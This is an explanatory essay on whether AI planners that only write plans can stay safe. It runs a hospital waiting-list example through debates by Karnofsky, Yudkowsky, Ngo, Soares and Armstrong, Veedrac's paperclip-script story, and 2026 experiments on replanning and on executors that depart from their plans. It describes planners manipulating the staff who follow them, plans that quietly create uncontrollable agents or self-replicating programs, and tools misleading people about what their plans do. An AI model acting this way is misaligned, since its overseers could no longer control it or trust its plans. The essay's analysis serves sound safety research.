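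A less drastic remedy is to have reviewers rate how well a plan would work if staff followed it, and to check those ratings in trials where the hospital randomly chooses which wards must carry it out. That breaks the link between trust and whether staff follow the plan, and S would again score higher, 0.70 to 0.60. But staff in those wards could not refuse the plan.

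## Why a plan can be dangerous even if the planner never acts

Suppose the hospital's planner ranks plans by how far they would shorten the list if staff followed them, and persuasive wording earns no reward. The best plan might still be to install the autonomous booking program. "Stable" here means that people can follow the planner's best plans without accidentally creating an agent, or anything else they cannot stop.

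### What Karnofsky's program leaves out

In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), Singularity Institute co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that Karnofsky's program was short because four of its parts were "magical", meaning that nobody had said how they worked. These parts understood what the user wanted, predicted the results of actions, found a good plan without trying every possible one, and explained the plan to the user.

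Karnofsky's loop tries every action on a list, but even a route finder doesn't check every route. For route finding, Yudkowsky would have considered a method such as weighted A*, which skips most routes and guarantees only that its answer is within a known factor of the best. Nobody has such a method ready for harder problems. Anyone can count the moves in a given solution to a Rubik's Cube, yet by Yudkowsky's account it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves any position in 20. He inferred that a planner able to beat humanity at such problems must be able to do original research and write its own code. If so, its best plans may include programs that no person has studied.

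This danger applies to planners for problems people can't solve themselves, which are the planners people would most like to have. Google Maps doesn't pose it, and neither does a planner that only rearranges operating sessions.

The explaining step gets harder along with the planning. The chess computer Deep Blue could justify a pawn move only with a tree of billions of possible continuations. A planner might propose a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and nobody could work out by hand whether the protein would fold as predicted. (Programs such as AlphaFold 2 have since become good at predicting folds, so a biologist could now check that claim, but only by trusting a second program.)

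People can reject any plan they don't understand. That is probably enough for the hospital, since managers can follow most sensible ideas about waiting lists, but for the cancer protein it would mean turning down the cure. How much people lose by following this rule depends on how hard a plan is to check, which can be different from how hard it is to find. A 20-move solution to a Rubik's Cube is hard to find, but anyone can check it by turning the cube. People can't test a new protein's effects on the body by reading its sequence.

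The hospital could instead make clarity part of the score, but then the score depends on the reader again. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter, Viliam Bur, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that the patient will soon die whatever happens. The patient despairs and commits suicide, as the program predicted. The report was accurate, and the disease is gone at no cost. If the score counted only the result, a false report could get the highest score if it led the patient to the right treatment.

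### Printing the plan by a fixed routine

Karnofsky replied in the comments with a more careful design. A program would compute the best policy using AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical specification of an ideal agent. A fixed routine would print the policy in readable form, and another would answer questions about its effects. Neither routine would maximise anything, so the program would display a plan without optimising the effect of displaying it. People would study the output, adjust the program until the policy looked safe, and then carry out the policy by other means.

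Yudkowsky doubted that a fixed routine could translate the plans. AIXI's policy is a series of raw outputs, and it makes its predictions with programs that may represent the world in any way. A routine that lists a plan's effects also needs a way to pick out the ones people care about, because listing every effect would never finish. He imagined two plans for getting his grandmother out of a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. The routine may leave that out if it isn't built to treat music as valuable. He thought someone might conceivably build a planner whose reasoning people could read without the program modelling what they understand, but that it would be hard.

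Karnofsky answered that nobody could make sense of Google Maps' internal calculations either, but that its map was a good enough explanation of them. As a counterexample, Yudkowsky gave the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict which films people would like. The entry blended 107 algorithms. Karnofsky suspected that its developers had good ways of seeing why it recommended a film, and the two did not discuss the point further.

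Language models have made part of this dispute obsolete because they write their plans in ordinary language, so nobody has to translate a string of motor commands. But the text comes from the trained network rather than a fixed routine.

Even a perfect display would prevent only manipulation through the display. If the best plan is to install the booking program, a fixed routine will print that plan accurately, but the program will still do the same things once staff install it.

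### A planner that only writes plans down

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in September 2021, when he and Richard Ngo, a more optimistic AI safety researcher, debated how hard it would be to make AI safe over the chat service Discord. Yudkowsky was thinking about very powerful plans. He expected that somebody would have to use an early AGI to stop everyone else from building one that destroys the world. His stand-in for such an act was building self-replicating machines that melt the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI.

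Ngo asked about a system that makes far better plans than any person but "just writes them down for humans to look at". Yudkowsky asked how it chose which plans to write down. If an AI designs nanomachines, he said, it makes no obvious difference to safety whether the AI sends the DNA sequences to a laboratory or people retype them into an email. Ngo expected him to object that feedback would train the system to write plans that people approve of. Yudkowsky accepted that objection but argued that the system would be dangerous even if its designers got exactly what they asked for. It would still produce plans that lead to high-scoring outcomes when people follow them, and he said the danger comes from "the work you're trying to do", regardless of what does it.

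Ngo then described a planner that, unlike a system trying to achieve something in its own situation, is given a goal and a situation, possibly imaginary, and works out how to get from the situation to the goal. Yudkowsky agreed that this was coherent and said it would be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous". He doubted that training would reliably produce a planner concerned only with hypothetical cases. People would also want to use it on their real situation, and a plan that would kill the planner's operators in the hypothetical case might kill them in the real one too.

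Nate Soares, who was moderating, pointed out that one system only describes plans while the other executes them. Yudkowsky agreed but said the planner was "only one line of outer shell command away" from the dangerous system. That is true of the code, but it is little help in judging the risk unless we know whether anybody will add the line. The nanomachine example is stronger because people carry out the plan themselves and still can't tell what it will do.

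Ngo also wondered whether training could produce a system that spent 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan, perhaps by letting it output only a short, high-level description. Yudkowsky answered that a designer of nanosystems that spent 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators would be lethal. He said he could write a perfectly safe program that output a short plan, such as one that printed an instruction telling Ngo to save the world. But a plan is useful when people could not have found it themselves, and he thought the danger came from how hard the system had to work to find it. He made an exception for mathematics, saying that if a machine-checkable proof of some theorem were enough to save the world, he would have switched to working on that immediately.

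Two months later Rohin Shah sent Yudkowsky a draft summary of the debate for a newsletter on AI alignment. Shah had written that Yudkowsky conceded that a system that states plans without executing them might be a small improvement. Yudkowsky corrected this, saying it would be no significant improvement if the plans were to be powerful enough, in human hands, to save the world. If the plans were much weaker, he said, the AI would be "strategically isomorphic to a rock", meaning about as useful as one.

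Shah himself thought the restriction raises the level of intelligence at which failure becomes fatal. People who carry out a plan can cause their own extinction only if the plan is too complicated for them to realise where it is leading. He thought there was a reasonable chance that the restriction would keep people safe up to the level of AI needed for the world-saving act.

Yudkowsky and Shah disagree less than they seem to. Yudkowsky was talking about plans that transform the world, and Shah about how capable a planner must be before people reading its plans miss a catastrophe. Whether planning-only AI helps depends on how many useful plans a planner below that level can produce. Such a planner could produce nearly all the useful plans at a hospital, such as one that removes 500 names from the list, but it may not be able to produce any plan for melting the world's GPUs.

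Shah also expected AI systems to move gradually from shallow rules of thumb to deep planning, and thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change. If the change is gradual, people should encounter bad plans they can recognise before ones they can't.

### The planner as a resource

Yudkowsky's argument covers dangerous plans of any kind. Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote *Thinking inside the box*, had described one kind in *Tools want to become agents* (2014). A planner looks for the most effective way to reach a goal with the resources its controller has, such as energy, money and influence. Those resources include the planner itself, which is clever and may be able to improve itself. Armstrong therefore argued that, for almost any goal, the best plan is to turn the planner into an agent with that goal.

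The plan need not state this openly. It might copy the planner's software into another program, or turn the planner into an agent as a side effect of something complicated. It might also lead people to consult the planner often and always follow its advice. Soares argues that a plan might even delegate because nobody could write out all the necessary instructions in advance. *Why long plans need feedback from the world* covers this argument.

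Armstrong's argument establishes that such plans may rank high. His title, and his remark that the tool is "motivated" to make people turn it into an agent, suggest that it also has a motive. But a planner can put delegation first because that plan scores best, just as a route finder puts the motorway first. It would rank the plans in the same order if managers started refusing to delegate, so it isn't an agent by Kenton and colleagues' test. Armstrong added that a tool might mislead people about this part of its plan, depending on how they programmed its preferences. To do that, the planner would also have to score the effect of what it displays, which the rest of his argument doesn't require.

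Delegation can rank first only if the world model represents the planner, or some similar program, as something that could act, and the search includes plans that use it. Google Maps meets neither condition. The score must also leave out most of the downsides of losing control. Armstrong called his argument "somewhat weaker" than an earlier one about AIs with limited goals. He was confident that he could set up a toy case in which the tool's top plan was to become an agent, but he acknowledged in the comments that the real question was how far this generalised to the real world.

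One commenter thought that telling the tool to do a finite task and stop would rule out delegation, since an agent with a permanent goal would not stop. Someone replied that the tool can suggest a plan and stop, as instructed, and the plan can still create an agent. The instruction has to cover the plan's effects as well as the program's running time, and nobody in the discussion had a precise way to write that.

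Limits on resources might do better, though a spending limit probably wouldn't help the hospital, because a booking program costs less to run than Saturday surgery. A limit on authority would help. If every step in a plan has to be something a named member of staff decides and does, the booking program breaks the rule however well it would perform. But the hospital would also lose harmless automation, and someone would have to check that the named staff were really making the decisions.

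### A request for paperclips

Armstrong assumed that the planner searches for the best plan. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022), by Veedrac, tells a story about an AI that doesn't, a language model that predicts text. It has better intuition than any human but no memory between uses, and each pass through the network is equivalent to about ten seconds of human thought. It has no goals of its own and doesn't know what computer it is running on.

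A model's owner asks it for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests buying some online. When the owner asks for a better way, the model replies with a short script. The script prompts a language model for a list of ways to get paperclips. For each idea, it prompts the language model again for code to carry the idea out, then runs whatever code comes back. The command the script uses to call the language model is a guess, since the model that wrote the script has no way to check what the real one is.

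In the story's main line, the owner reads the script, sees that it would run unchecked code, and doesn't use it, so nothing bad happens. Veedrac then asks what would have happened if the owner had run it. It might have crashed or placed many orders. But one of its calls to the model might have returned a suggestion to measure the time remaining and pass that figure to later calls. To do this, the new code has to rebuild the script that started it, so the programs can now revise their own structure. They multiply and spread to other machines using commands saved in the owner's history. One branch records its results in a database, becomes better organised than the others and shuts them down. The result is an agent that pursues paperclips, made of crude scripts around an unchanged model.

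The owner then tries banning things, but each ban rules out one route to a powerful result while the owner keeps asking for a powerful result. When the owner forbids the model to call itself, it suggests calling a different model. When the owner asks only for advice on running a paperclip factory, the model helps to invent self-replicating nanotechnology, which anyone with the right string of instructions could use to kill everybody. When the owner gives that up and asks only for improvements to existing technology, computers get so much better that somebody else builds a dangerous AI.

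A commenter on *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* complained that it presented a high-level intuition as an argument, and rejected the idea that agency is unrelated to how strongly a system optimises. The criticism fits the second half of the story, where the scripts succeed only if a long series of things goes right, and Veedrac doesn't estimate how likely that is. The first half assumes much less. A model without goals can write a program that pursues one simply because such a program is a good answer to the question.

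The main storyline also supports Karnofsky, since a person read the plan and declined it. Veedrac grants that declining would have been harder if an intelligent agent had been trying to get the owner to run the script.

### How often a search picks delegation

The owner got the script by asking for something better. A program that generates many plans and keeps the best applies the same pressure automatically, and the number of plans matters a great deal. Eli, a commenter who sketched a planning oracle for curing cancer, imagined it generating hundreds or perhaps millions of plans, ranking them with a model of what the user likes, and explaining the highest-ranked ones.

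Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of the plans that the hospital's planner generates hands the job to an autonomous program, and that every such plan outscores every plan that doesn't. The best of *N* plans then delegates whenever the batch contains at least one delegating plan, which happens with probability

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{N}.$$

| Plans generated | Delegating plans always score highest | They score like any others | They score highest, but a filter removes 99% of them |
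|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.01% | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 0.01% | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 0.01% | 63% |

A planner tested on batches of 100 would look safe 99 times out of 100, but with the same network parameters it would recommend delegation almost every time in batches of 100,000.

The calculation assumes that the planner generates each plan independently and that the share of delegating plans stays fixed. The assumption about scores matters most. If delegating plans tend to score badly, perhaps because new software usually fails in hospitals, a larger search makes them even less likely to win. A modest advantage isn't enough for them to usually win either. If scores follow a bell curve and delegating plans score one standard deviation higher on average, the best of 100,000 plans is a delegating one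 only about 0.5% of the time. Armstrong's argument therefore depends on delegation being much better than the alternatives, which is more plausible for a goal like curing cancer than for shortening a six-month waiting list.

Managers could still reject the delegating plans. A batch of 100,000 plans contains about ten of them, so if the display shows a ranked list, managers who recognise all ten will find an ordinary plan in about eleventh place. But if they have a 5% chance of missing each one, there is a 40% chance that they will accept a delegating plan before they reach an ordinary one. A batch of a million contains about a hundred delegating plans, which raises that chance to more than 99%.

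Another option is to score plans on their own properties as well as their outcomes. Ngo suggested this in 2021, proposing systems that aim for plans with certain qualities, such as deference to the user. According to Shah's summary, Yudkowsky replied that this is possible but tends to weaken the planning, and that the first AGI probably won't work that way. Some weakening may be acceptable for the hospital. It could reject any plan that installs software that can change rosters, or prefer plans that staff can reverse.

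If such a rule catches 99% of delegating plans, the hospital can search a hundred times as many plans at the same risk, as the last column of the table illustrates. In practice the benefit would probably be smaller, because the plans it misses are the ones whose descriptions don't look like delegation, and managers will find those hard to recognise too. Eli saw a similar problem with the model of the user, since a large search may find plans that the model wrongly rates highly.

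Training can produce the same effect without a large search. Suppose the hospital generates 100 plans for each request, keeps the best, and trains the planner to imitate the winners. About 1% of the winners delegate, so after training about 1% of the planner's plans do. When the hospital repeats the process, the best of the 100 plans delegates 63% of the time, and after a third round almost every plan does, although nobody ever rewarded the planner for acting. The hospital can prevent this by removing delegating plans before each round of training, but only if somebody recognises them while they make up just 1% of the winners.

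## Why long plans need feedback from the world

Even if the hospital rejects every plan that hands control to a program, its planner still has to write instructions for the next six months. A flu outbreak in the second month could make the instructions for the fifth month useless. Staff can avoid this problem by reporting what happened and asking for the next step. The arrangement counts as stable if the planner and the staff who follow its instructions do not come to act together as a single agent.

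### Three ways to plan six months

A *one-shot plan* fixes every step in advance. The hospital might open two theatres every Saturday until the end of June, whatever happens to the list. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) calls this an open-loop system, because it receives one observation at the start and then carries out a set sequence of actions. A *branching plan* is also complete before anyone acts, but it gives a different next step for each possible result, such as hiring agency nurses if more than three of the regular ones are ill. With *replanning*, the planner writes a new plan, or only the next step, after each result comes in. (*Why a planner gains from seeking information* works out how much a single observation is worth.)

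A branching plan can do as well as replanning if it covers everything that might happen. The trouble is its length. Suppose managers make a decision twice a month, so that there are 12 decisions in all, and each decision can have any of 10 results. The plan needs one entry for the first decision, 10 for the second, 100 for the third, and so on:

$$1 + 10 + 10^2 + \dots + 10^{11} = \frac{10^{12}-1}{9} = 111{,}111{,}111{,}111.$$

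A complete plan therefore has about 111 billion decision points, which would take a manager about 3,500 years to read at one per second. The hospital will reach only 12 of them. A planner that replans may have to search extensively at each of those 12, but it can ignore everything that could have happened and didn't.

### Soares's four answers

Nate Soares raised this problem in a later discussion of the debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky, which he had moderated. He imagined someone trying to write down in advance everything a biologist would do during a research project. The tree of possible experiments would be too big to store and would take too long to work out. A surprising result often forces a scientist to rethink the whole subject, and the planner would have to do that rethinking for every result that might occur. A one-line instruction to run experiments and think about the results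 could replace the tree, but somebody or something would then have to do the thinking.

*Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* makes a similar argument about research on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Researchers cannot predict the obstacles in such a project, which are often unlike any they have met before. An AI that could finish the project would therefore have to work out new strategies along the way.

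Soares thought that an oracle faced with a problem like this could give four kinds of answer.

| The oracle's answer | What people get |
|---|---|
| No plan found | Nothing they can use |
| Memory and time exhausted | Nothing they can use |
| A plan that runs a reasoner in real time | A second system, which they have to make safe |
| A request for live observations, with one local action in return each time | A system that steers events through them |

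Soares doubted that a plan to run a reasoner would come with a clear design that people could check. Designing a mind is hard, and he expected people to build a capable but messy learning system well before any oracle could describe a tidy one. The oracle might then propose using the messy system, whose goals nobody could read. Armstrong had also concluded that the best plan may involve creating an agent, but his reason was that the planner is a valuable resource. Soares's reason was that nobody can write the plan out in full, so it leaves decisions to a reasoner.

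Soares did not claim that every hard problem is like this. He thought people might cure cancer with an enormous amount of fast trial and error. A plan to test every compound in a library on tumour cells, for example, needs no branches.

### One agent made of two parts

Suppose the hospital's planner gives the last of Soares's answers. On the first Monday it prints an instruction to move two nurses from ward 5 to theatre 3. Staff move the nurses and type in the new length of the list, and the planner, which only ever displays text, prints another instruction.

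Now suppose that Saturday operating starts to make the list longer, because nurses who work on Saturdays take weekdays off. Staff with a one-shot plan keep opening the theatres every Saturday until June. Staff who consult the planner report the longer list, and the planner revises its estimate of what Saturday sessions do and instructs them to stop the sessions. Together, the planner and the staff change their actions because the effects of those actions have changed, so the pair passes Kenton and colleagues' test for an agent. This depends on the planner using the results to correct its predictions. Feedback alone would not be enough, since a thermostat gets a new reading after each action and still fails the test.

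An analyst who studied only the planner or only the staff would miss that the two together pursue a shorter list, as with the actor and critic that Kenton and colleagues describe. If the staff always obey, they have no more control over what happens than a robot's motors do.

Staff can refuse a step, but they can learn little about the plan from a single step. A strong chess program's move may look pointless until ten moves later, and few managers would object to moving two nurses. The hospital could ask the planner to print its whole current plan with each step. Managers would then have up to 12 plans to read instead of one, but they could see where each step was leading and notice when the plan changed direction.

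### Could a perfect book beat a champion?

Soares gave chess as an example of a problem too large for a one-shot plan. No program can list all its moves before the game, because they depend on how the opponent replies. Other people in the discussion thought he had exaggerated how often a plan needs a reasoner.

A plan can be much shorter than the full tree. Suppose the hospital's best step depends only on the date and on which of 10 ranges the length of the list falls into, not on how the list reached that length. The plan then needs one entry for the first decision and 10 for each of the other 11, for a total of 111 entries instead of 111 billion.

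Some results may also be much more likely than others. Eleven results come in before the last decision, each with 10 possible outcomes, so there are 100 billion sequences. If one outcome has a 90% chance each time, a plan that covers a tiny fraction of the sequences will usually be enough.

| The plan covers | Sequences written out | Chance of covering what happens, if one result has a 90% chance | Chance if all 10 are equally likely |
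|---|---|---|---|
| The expected result every time | 1 | 31% | 1 in 100 billion |
| Up to one surprise | 100 | 70% | 1 in 1 billion |
| Up to two surprises | 4,555 | 91% | 1 in 22 million |

One commenter thought a good chess coach could write instructions for beating a particular amateur at least once, and that a clever enough author might be able to write instructions for beating an expert. This led to an argument about whether a perfect chess book could let a beginner beat Magnus Carlsen, a former world champion.

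If the author could predict Carlsen perfectly, the book would need only one list of moves, which would fit on half a page. An author who had to guess would need to cover many possible replies. A sceptic pointed out that even if each move in a 40-move line is 98% certain, the whole line comes up only about 45% of the time. The sceptic used records of past games to estimate that the first six moves of a real opening would come up 20% of the time. Carlsen could also play something unusual as soon as he suspected what was going on.

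The book might instead teach the beginner to play well. Ordinary advice, such as capturing towards the centre, already applies to a huge number of positions. One supporter imagined a book with a hundred new concepts, each as useful as existing ones and explained so well that readers remember it easily. The sceptic replied that a beginner would still calculate more slowly than Carlsen and blunder more, and that chess books help people improve faster but don't make them strong at once. But the sceptic became more open to the idea after another commenter mentioned research on "machine teaching", which studies how to choose the examples that teach a learner fastest.

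Somebody has to work out the replies to Carlsen's moves. The book's author can do it in advance if Carlsen is predictable enough, or the beginner can do it during the game if they have learned enough from the book. A textbook is probably the best case for planning-only AI, because once it is written, only the person who read it needs to keep reasoning. The hospital's planner could write a manual on managing waiting lists, and managers could then do their own replanning. For the much harder problems that Soares and Yudkowsky had in mind, it is far less clear that people could learn enough from a book or act on it quickly enough.

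Soares agreed that he had oversimplified, and that a plan can be compressed to some degree without a full reasoner. He still thought people could tell little about whether an AI is safe from knowing that it only generates plans. They would also need to know what kind of thinking the plan relies on, and why it would lead to good results. He had not found a world-saving act that needed only shallow reactions, but he encouraged others to look for one.

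### Fixed plans against replanning

In experiments with language models, the benefit of replanning varies greatly from task to task. It was very large in *VLCP* (Naouali, Wu and colleagues, 2026), where GPT-5.5 controlled a simulated robot arm by writing short programs. In one condition, the model wrote a program at the start and the arm used it for the whole attempt, up to 500 steps. In the other, the model saw new camera images every 50 steps and rewrote the program. The model completed 3.5% of 57 household tasks with a single program and 35.1% with rewriting. Each task ran only once per condition, so these figures are rough, but the gap is too big to be chance.

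The single program received the positions of the arm and the objects at every step, so it could include branches instead of a fixed list of movements, but it still usually failed. Rewriting the program helped the arm recover from mistakes. After 27.3% of failed grasps, a later program had the arm go back and lift the object.

Frequent replanning also helped in *Replanning in Planar Pushing with Learned Dynamics* (2026), in which a controller pushed a block using a learned model of how the block moves. The controller succeeded on an average of 33.7 of 64 tasks when it replanned at every step, and on 12.9 when it replanned every six steps.

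The difference was much smaller on websites. Shahnovsky and Dror (2026), in *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents*, gave 812 tasks to GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model. It completed 38.41% of them when it chose one step at a time and 36.29% when it wrote a full plan first. One task asked how long it takes to walk from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to Harvard and then drive to the airport. The plan written in advance left out switching the map site to walking directions, an omission that a person looking at the page would have noticed. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) found that when models rewrote their plans after exploring a site, the new plans looked less like the ones people had written, but the models completed more of the subgoals in them.

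*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent advantage to planning step by step when looking up facts, compared with writing a full plan and replanning only when a step failed. Across four models and five sets of questions, the two methods were about equally accurate overall, and full plans generally needed a third to half as much text. On one set, GPT-5-mini got 90.1% right with full plans and 91.2% step by step, but working step by step meant reading more than four times as much. Gemini 3 Flash sometimes did much worse step by step, and it often repeated a search that had already failed. On another set, it repeated itself on 29.3% of questions when working step by step and on 1.9% with full plans.

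With this arrangement, it is obvious when to replan a database lookup, because a failed lookup returns nothing. A lookup also doesn't change the database. The arrangement would suit a cautious hospital in that managers could read a complete plan and look at it again only when something went wrong, but a bad roster may look fine for weeks, so they might not know when to replan.

Better models may also need less feedback. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to judge plans without carrying them out. GPT-4o's complete plans were correct 19.5% of the time, and its next steps, chosen after seeing earlier results, were correct 57.6% of the time. For the newer GPT-5, the figures were 74.5% and 77.4%. A next step is easier to get right than a complete plan, so the two scores are not directly comparable, but complete plans improved more. The judge could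 not test whether a plan would still work if something unexpected happened.

### Executors that make their own plans

Even a good fixed plan doesn't show what will happen if the executor departs from it. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (September 2026), Oota, Herrera and colleagues had language models write plans and then carry them out one action at a time. The executor's instructions included the plan, but nothing forced the executor to follow it. The researchers counted a run as keeping the plan's structure if it completed the planned steps in order, however many extra actions it took in between.

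Most runs failed this test on three of the four benchmarks, which covered simulated household chores, website tasks and software repairs. Three models were tested on each. In eight of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, between 22% and 45% of runs kept the structure, and in the ninth 12% did. Rates were higher on the fourth benchmark, another set of website tasks, at 42% to 68%. Models kept to longer plans much less often. On the household chores, they kept to 37–50% of plans with four or five steps and 5–21% of plans with six or seven. These percentages are approximate, because the program that checked the runs agreed only modestly with human annotators, who also agreed only modestly with each other.

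The executors did their own replanning. They had the plan, but after each result they chose what to do next, and they often departed from the plan. A manager who approves a plan for such an executor has not approved what it will do. Even if the planner were a tool by any definition, the system would still contain an agent, the executor.

Oota and colleagues also built executors whose program code holds them to the plan's structure. With the model DeepSeek-V4, the best of these raised success from 48% to 92% on the household chores and from 36% to 44% on the software repairs. The 92% came from an executor that carries out several plans and keeps the best run, which a hospital cannot do with six months of surgery. With the same model and chores, an executor that followed one fixed plan succeeded 56% of the time, and one that could revise the plan after each step succeeded 63%.

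Across the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, revising the plan beat following a fixed one in seven and lost in five. An executor held to a fixed plan beat one that wasn't held to its plan in nine combinations, tied in one and lost in two. The plans also differed between these conditions, so enforcement may not explain the whole difference. Still, making the executor follow an approved plan would usually not have hurt performance on these tasks.

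### Using results without training on them

Replanning and outcome-based training both use results, but only training selects the planner based on the effects of its text. In replanning, when staff report that the list has grown, their report is added to the planner's next request and the planner's parameters stay the same.

Naouali and colleagues got their tenfold improvement without any training, by showing new images to a model with frozen parameters. The system also saved code for later attempts, but it discarded only code that failed to load, so it did not select for code that led to success. The model and the arm together responded to results without the model itself changing.

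The hospital could likewise replan for years with a planner that nobody had trained on results. The planner and the staff would together form an agent while they worked together, and the staff could end that arrangement if they stopped reporting results or stopped following the planner's instructions. If training had made the planner itself an agent, it would still be one the next time someone asked it for a one-shot plan.

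Replanning can make a planner more persuasive if it chooses its words for their effect on staff. When staff report that they ignored Monday's step, this planner learns that Monday's wording failed and can try different wording on Tuesday. A planner that scores each step as if staff will follow it learns only that nobody has done Monday's step yet.

Replanning also leaves a record of every instruction and what happened next, which is the data that outcome-based training needs. The hospital would have to keep these records out of later training to avoid selecting the planner for its effects. Training the planner to imitate only the instructions from its most successful six months would also select it for its effects.

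## Why a planner gains from seeking information

When staff replan with the hospital's planner, they give it new information even if it hasn't requested any. A planner can often make even better recommendations if it seeks out information first, which gives developers a reason to let it look things up, ask questions or run trials. Planning and acting stay separate here if the planner can show what information would help and people decide whether to collect it.

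### What a survey is worth

Suppose operations at the hospital keep starting late. The cause is either a staff shortage, with probability 0.6, or bad scheduling, with probability 0.4. Plan A is to hire agency nurses, and plan B is to rebuild the timetable.

| Plan | Value if staff are short | Value if scheduling is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, hire nurses | 10 | 0 | 6.0 |
| B, rebuild the timetable | 2 | 8 | 4.4 |

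Without more information, the best choice is A, with an expected value of 6. If managers could learn the cause for certain, they would pick A in one case and B in the other, for an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2. The *value of information* is the expected value of the best choice with the information minus the expected value of the best choice without it, so learning the cause for certain is worth 9.2 − 6 = 3.2.

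A staff survey that identifies the right cause 80% of the time is worth less. If it points to a shortage, the probability of a shortage rises to 86% and A is still the better plan. If it points to scheduling, the probability of a shortage falls to 27% and B is better. Following the survey has an expected value of 0.6 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2) + 0.4 × (0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0) = 7.6, a gain of 1.6. A survey that is right only 60% of the time is worth nothing, because A is at least as good as B whatever the result.

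### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected value of an ideal decision-maker's choice. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, gives a short proof. Let *g(a, e)* be the part of plan *a*'s expected value that comes from cases where the survey gives result *e*. Then

$$\max_a \sum_e g(a,e) \;\le\; \sum_e \max_a g(a,e).$$

The left side has to use one plan after every result, while the right side can use the best plan for each. In the hospital, A contributes 4.8 when the survey blames a shortage and 1.2 when it blames scheduling, and B contributes 1.6 and 2.8. The best single plan gets 4.8 + 1.2 = 6, and the best plan for each result gets 4.8 + 2.8 = 7.6. (Good was not the first to see this. Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in the 1920s, in a note published much later as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990).)

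A real planner can break several of the theorem's conditions. The information must be free in time and missed opportunities as well as money, so managers should skip a survey if these losses total more than 1.6 on the same scale. Collecting the information also must not change the relevant facts. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks that it is dry by lighting it. Similarly, a survey that asks nurses whether they are overworked may prompt some of them to leave.

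The decision-maker must also read the result correctly, choose the best plan given that result, and know in advance that it will do both. A planner that recommended B whatever the survey result would get 4.4, which is worse than having no survey.

Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, describe a stranger failure. Someone glances at an unmarked clock whose single hand points in one of 60 directions, and can judge its position only to within one step either way. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities. Two of those are even, so a bet that costs 60 cents and pays a dollar on "even" looks attractive, but it loses. If the hand is at an even position, the same bet on "odd" looks attractive and loses. A person who knows this should therefore refuse to look. The example requires that people can receive evidence without knowing exactly what it is, which philosophers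 dispute.

Skyrms also shows that the theorem fails in evidential decision theory, which values an act partly for what it indicates about the world. In Newcomb's problem, a player can take a closed box alone or take both the box and a visible thousand dollars. A predictor has put a million dollars in the box only if it predicted that the player would take the box alone. An evidential player would turn down a free look inside, because after looking they would take both whatever they saw, and taking both is evidence that the box is empty.

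None of these exceptions matters much for an ordinary hospital survey. The practical risks are that the survey costs too much, disturbs the staff, or is misread by the planner.

### Which information can matter

An analyst can often tell whether information could be worth anything without knowing the numbers. Everitt and colleagues proved the condition for a single decision, using the same causal influence diagrams as for control incentives. The analyst adds an arrow from a variable *X*, which the decision must not itself affect, to the decision *D*. *X* can then have value if and only if the diagram does *not* guarantee that

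$$X \perp U^D \mid \left(\mathrm{Pa}^D \cup \{D\}\right) \setminus \{X\}.$$

Here *U<sup>D</sup>* is the part of the reward that the decision can influence, and *Pa<sup>D</sup>* is everything the decision-maker observes. The formula means that *X* adds no information about that reward once the other observations and the decision are known.

In the hospital, the survey result and the success of the plan both depend on the real cause of the delays:

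$$\text{survey} \leftarrow \text{cause} \rightarrow \text{success} \leftarrow \text{plan}.$$

If the planner already knows what causes the delays, the survey adds nothing. Some facts are useful only in combination. Knowing that a ward manager tends to blame the timetable doesn't help the planner explain the delays by itself, but it helps the planner interpret a survey which that manager filled in.

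With several decisions, the analyst has to repeat the test, deleting one useless arrow at a time until no useless arrows remain. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proves that an observation can have value exactly when its arrow survives this process. Suppose Monday's planner reads a report only to pass it on to Tuesday's planner in a note. Tuesday's planner reads the report anyway, so the analyst can delete the note's arrow, which makes Monday's reading useless too. The theorem applies when each decision can be optimised without knowing what rules the earlier decisions followed. It does not cover the value of remembering one's own past decisions.

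The reward also determines which facts are worth having. Take the sound plan and the persuasive plan from *How the training signal can turn a planner into an agent*. Suppose half the wards follow every plan, while the sceptical half follow the sound plan 50% of the time and the persuasive one 90% of the time. Under outcome-based training, a planner that cannot tell the wards apart does best by sending the persuasive plan everywhere, for an average score of 0.57. A planner that knows which wards are sceptical can average 0.62, a gain of 0.05. If the reward measured only the quality of the plan, this knowledge would not raise the score. Managers therefore have a reason to check what a planner's training rewarded if it keeps asking which staff are likely to object.

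### A gain is not yet a drive

A survey would improve the planner's recommendation, but that does not mean the planner will try to get one. Given plans A and B and a fixed set of data, Karnofsky's loop prints A and stops, even though the survey is worth 1.6. The gain affects the planner's behaviour only if the planner can produce one output that brings in information and a later one that uses it, and if training credits the first output for the better plan that follows.

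Much of the early reinforcement learning on language models gave no such credit. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a single-step decision, in which the model responds once to a prompt. If the hospital's planner responded by requesting a survey, the episode would end and the request would be scored as if it were the plan. If a request scores 0, training favours A, which scores 6.

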